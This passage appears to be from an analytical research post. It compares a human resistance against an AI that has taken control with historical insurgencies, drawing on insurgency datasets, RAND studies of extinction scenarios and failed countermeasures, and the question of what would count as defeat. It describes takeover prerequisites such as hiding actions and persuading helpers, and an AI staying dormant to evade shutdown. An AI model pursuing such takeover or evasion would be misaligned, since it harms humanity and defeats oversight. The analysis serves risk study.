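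Adding the missing cases might not change the overall base rate much. If researchers found 20 societies that had resisted and been destroyed, and added them to Connable and Libicki's 73 concluded wars, the insurgents' success rate would fall from 36 to 28 percent. The larger problem is that insurgents' chances in one group of wars can be very different from the average. Suppose the incumbent set out to destroy the whole population in 20 of 200 wars, and insurgents won one of those 20 and 72 of the other 180. They would have won 36.5 percent of all the wars, but only 5 percent of the wars of extermination.

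Whether an AI could kill everyone is disputed. Michael Vermeer describes a RAND study of the question in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

They concluded that even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The AI could also make the planet uninhabitable with a few hundred megatons of unusually powerful greenhouse gases, if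 it could produce them without being stopped.

Vermeer's team thought an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and hide its actions, and the ability to survive without human support. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that killing a population is easy once someone controls it, as historical genocides show. An AI in permanent control could also take as long as it liked.

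The reply is persuasive about what could follow a complete takeover, but it depends on the AI already having the control that Vermeer's team considered hard to obtain. Past genocides also required many people to carry them out, so an AI would need to command such people or replace them with machines.

### What would carry over from past wars

Even if people fighting an AI fit the role of insurgents, they could expect to succeed as often as insurgents have only if they had similar advantages. The table shows how each advantage might change in such a conflict.

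| Condition in past wars | What an AI might change | Side the change favours | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurgents have a foreign sanctuary | no border that the AI respects | AI | high if its control is worldwide, low if it holds one country |
| A foreign state sponsors them | no outside state, but perhaps a rival AI | probably AI | low |
| They can hide among civilians | much wider surveillance | AI | moderate |
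| Foreign occupiers can go home | no home to withdraw to | AI | moderate |
| Rulers need labour and taxes | machines replace workers | AI, once they can do so | high on direction, low on timing |
| Incumbents can negotiate | no communication, or no reason to keep a promise | probably AI | low |
| Incumbents can repair and resupply their forces | dependence on electricity, chips and maintenance | humans | moderate, until the AI can maintain itself |

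An AI that controlled infrastructure everywhere could pursue its enemies across any border, leaving them no sanctuary, though one that controlled a single country might be deterred by its neighbours' armies. In Connable and Libicki's table, insurgents without a sanctuary won 3 of 21 concluded wars (14 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 35 percent). Using this row, the closest match for an AI with such reach, cuts the estimate of the insurgents' chance of winning by more than half, even without adjusting for what is unusual about an AI.

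People could still hide in remote places with few machines. But a mountain range, unlike a friendly host state, supplies no weapons or money.

Insurgents can have a sponsor only if someone is outside the war. If the AI held only one country, other governments would have strong reasons to arm its opponents, but if it held the whole world, the only possible sponsor might be a rival AI. Karnofsky doubts that having many AIs would protect humans if the AIs were willing to coordinate against them, but the AIs might not be willing to do so.

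Humans who accepted a rival AI's help would also risk ending up under its rule. The Tlaxcalans fought beside Cortés against the Aztecs. They were treated better than other native peoples after the conquest, according to the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, but they still came under Spanish rule. A dataset could still record the fall of the Aztecs as a victory for rebels with a foreign sponsor.

Lyall and Wilson argue that modern armies often lose because they cannot tell rebels from civilians. An AI with access to cameras, phones and payment records would have less trouble, though how much less depends on its error rate. Suppose it watches a million people, of whom 1,000 are resisters, and flags 99 percent of the resisters and 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 990 resisters and 9,990 other people, so only 9 percent of those it flags are resisters. If it wrongly flags only 0.01 percent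 of the others, or about 100 people, then 91 percent of those it flags are resisters.

An incumbent that needs civilians to cooperate can't punish ten innocent people for every rebel without putting that cooperation at risk. An AI that did not need their cooperation might have no reason to avoid punishing innocent people, in which case even poor surveillance would be accurate enough to act on.

Insurgents have done especially well against rulers who could leave. France gave up Algeria and remained a rich and powerful country. Insurgents nearly always won wars for independence or majority rule, but they won only 18 of the 45 other decided wars in Connable and Libicki's table (40 percent). An AI fighting over the servers and power stations it ran on would be more like a government fighting for its survival. But an AI spread across many sites might abandon one region more readily than a government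 would, since it would have no voters or generals to answer to.

South Africa's white rulers also had no other country to return to, but they negotiated, partly because the economy depended on black workers, who could strike. An AI might not depend on human workers in this way. *Noosphere89's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that human labour may lose its economic value, and that adding a person to an AI company could make it less productive. A ruler that needs people less has less reason to make concessions to them. But until machines can run mines, power stations and chip factories without people, the AI would depend on the population it was fighting.

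An AI's need for electricity and working chips also gives its opponents something to attack. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three ways to exploit such weaknesses worldwide: shutting down the internet, releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, and setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. It found none reliable.

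For example, under the third option, one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would therefore take about 150 explosions. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the strength of the field inside tenfold. The pulses could also wreck the power supplies that humans needed to survive and keep fighting, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack on them.

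Guerrillas would not have these options anyway. They would be more likely to cut power to particular data centres, a local measure that Vermeer left out of his analysis. Participants in Smith and colleagues' exercises rated the US government's ability to shut down computer-controlled machines and infrastructure as poor, and were unsure which systems to disconnect first.

Preparation could improve humans' odds. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper with an optimistic view of protecting American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. If such protection worked, the AI might never become an incumbent that humans had to fight as insurgents.

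Insurgents can win concessions only from an incumbent that will bargain. Of the 34 concluded wars in Connable and Libicki's table that ended without negotiation, insurgents won 15, governments won 17 and only two had mixed endings. Mixed endings might therefore be rare in a war with an AI that would not negotiate, though nobody knows how the negotiated wars would have ended without negotiation.

The AI in Smith and colleagues' exercises did not communicate, and participants wanted to understand its motives before deciding how to respond. Vermeer did not study ways to deter, coerce or persuade a rogue AI, but thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy. An AI might have reasons to make deals, and Karnofsky imagines AIs promising better treatment to humans who help them. Trust would be harder to establish, because an AI that was growing more powerful could break an agreement later,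 when nobody could enforce it.

These changes are not independent reasons for pessimism, because many of them depend on whether the AI needs people. Strikes would do little harm to an AI that could do without human workers, and it would have less reason to spare civilians or make concessions. If it did need human workers, several conditions that helped past insurgents would return together.

### What would count as a win or a draw

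Karnofsky defines defeat by AI as a situation in which people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The table compares this definition with Lyall and Wilson's coding rule, treating humans as the insurgents.

| How the conflict ends | Lyall and Wilson's rule | Karnofsky's definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans shut down the AI and regain control | insurgent win | no defeat |
| The AI concedes self-government in part of the world | draw | defeat only if people cannot leave |
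| The AI feeds people but gives them no say | incumbent win | defeat if it confines them or forces them to work |
| Scattered survivors live where the AI ignores them | incumbent win | unclear |
| Nobody survives | incumbent win | defeat |

Lyall and Wilson's rule puts the last three endings in the same category, although the differences would matter a great deal to the people involved. Grouping them together matters less in the datasets, where a government victory rarely meant the death of everyone the insurgents claimed to represent. Vermeer's finding that some people would probably survive most disasters therefore matters for estimating the risk of extinction, but it doesn't make a human victory more likely.

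Under Connable and Libicki's rule for breakaway regions, the self-governing human reserve in the second row could count as a victory, even if the AI held the rest of the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably would not expect this outcome, because an AI that wanted all of the Earth's resources would have no reason to leave a region alone.

It would also be hard to tell when humans had won. If the AI were the rebel, it could stay inactive long enough to count as defeated under Sullivan and Karreth's rule while an unused copy of it remained on a forgotten server.

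A defeat by an AI might also be much harder to reverse than the defeats of the PKK and Azerbaijan, which both fought again. In Connable and Libicki's table, the 64 percent of concluded wars that insurgents did not win include compromises and defeats after which people could rebuild or try again. Someone who applies the 36 percent figure to a war with an AI has to consider that the other 64 percent might include the end of humanity.
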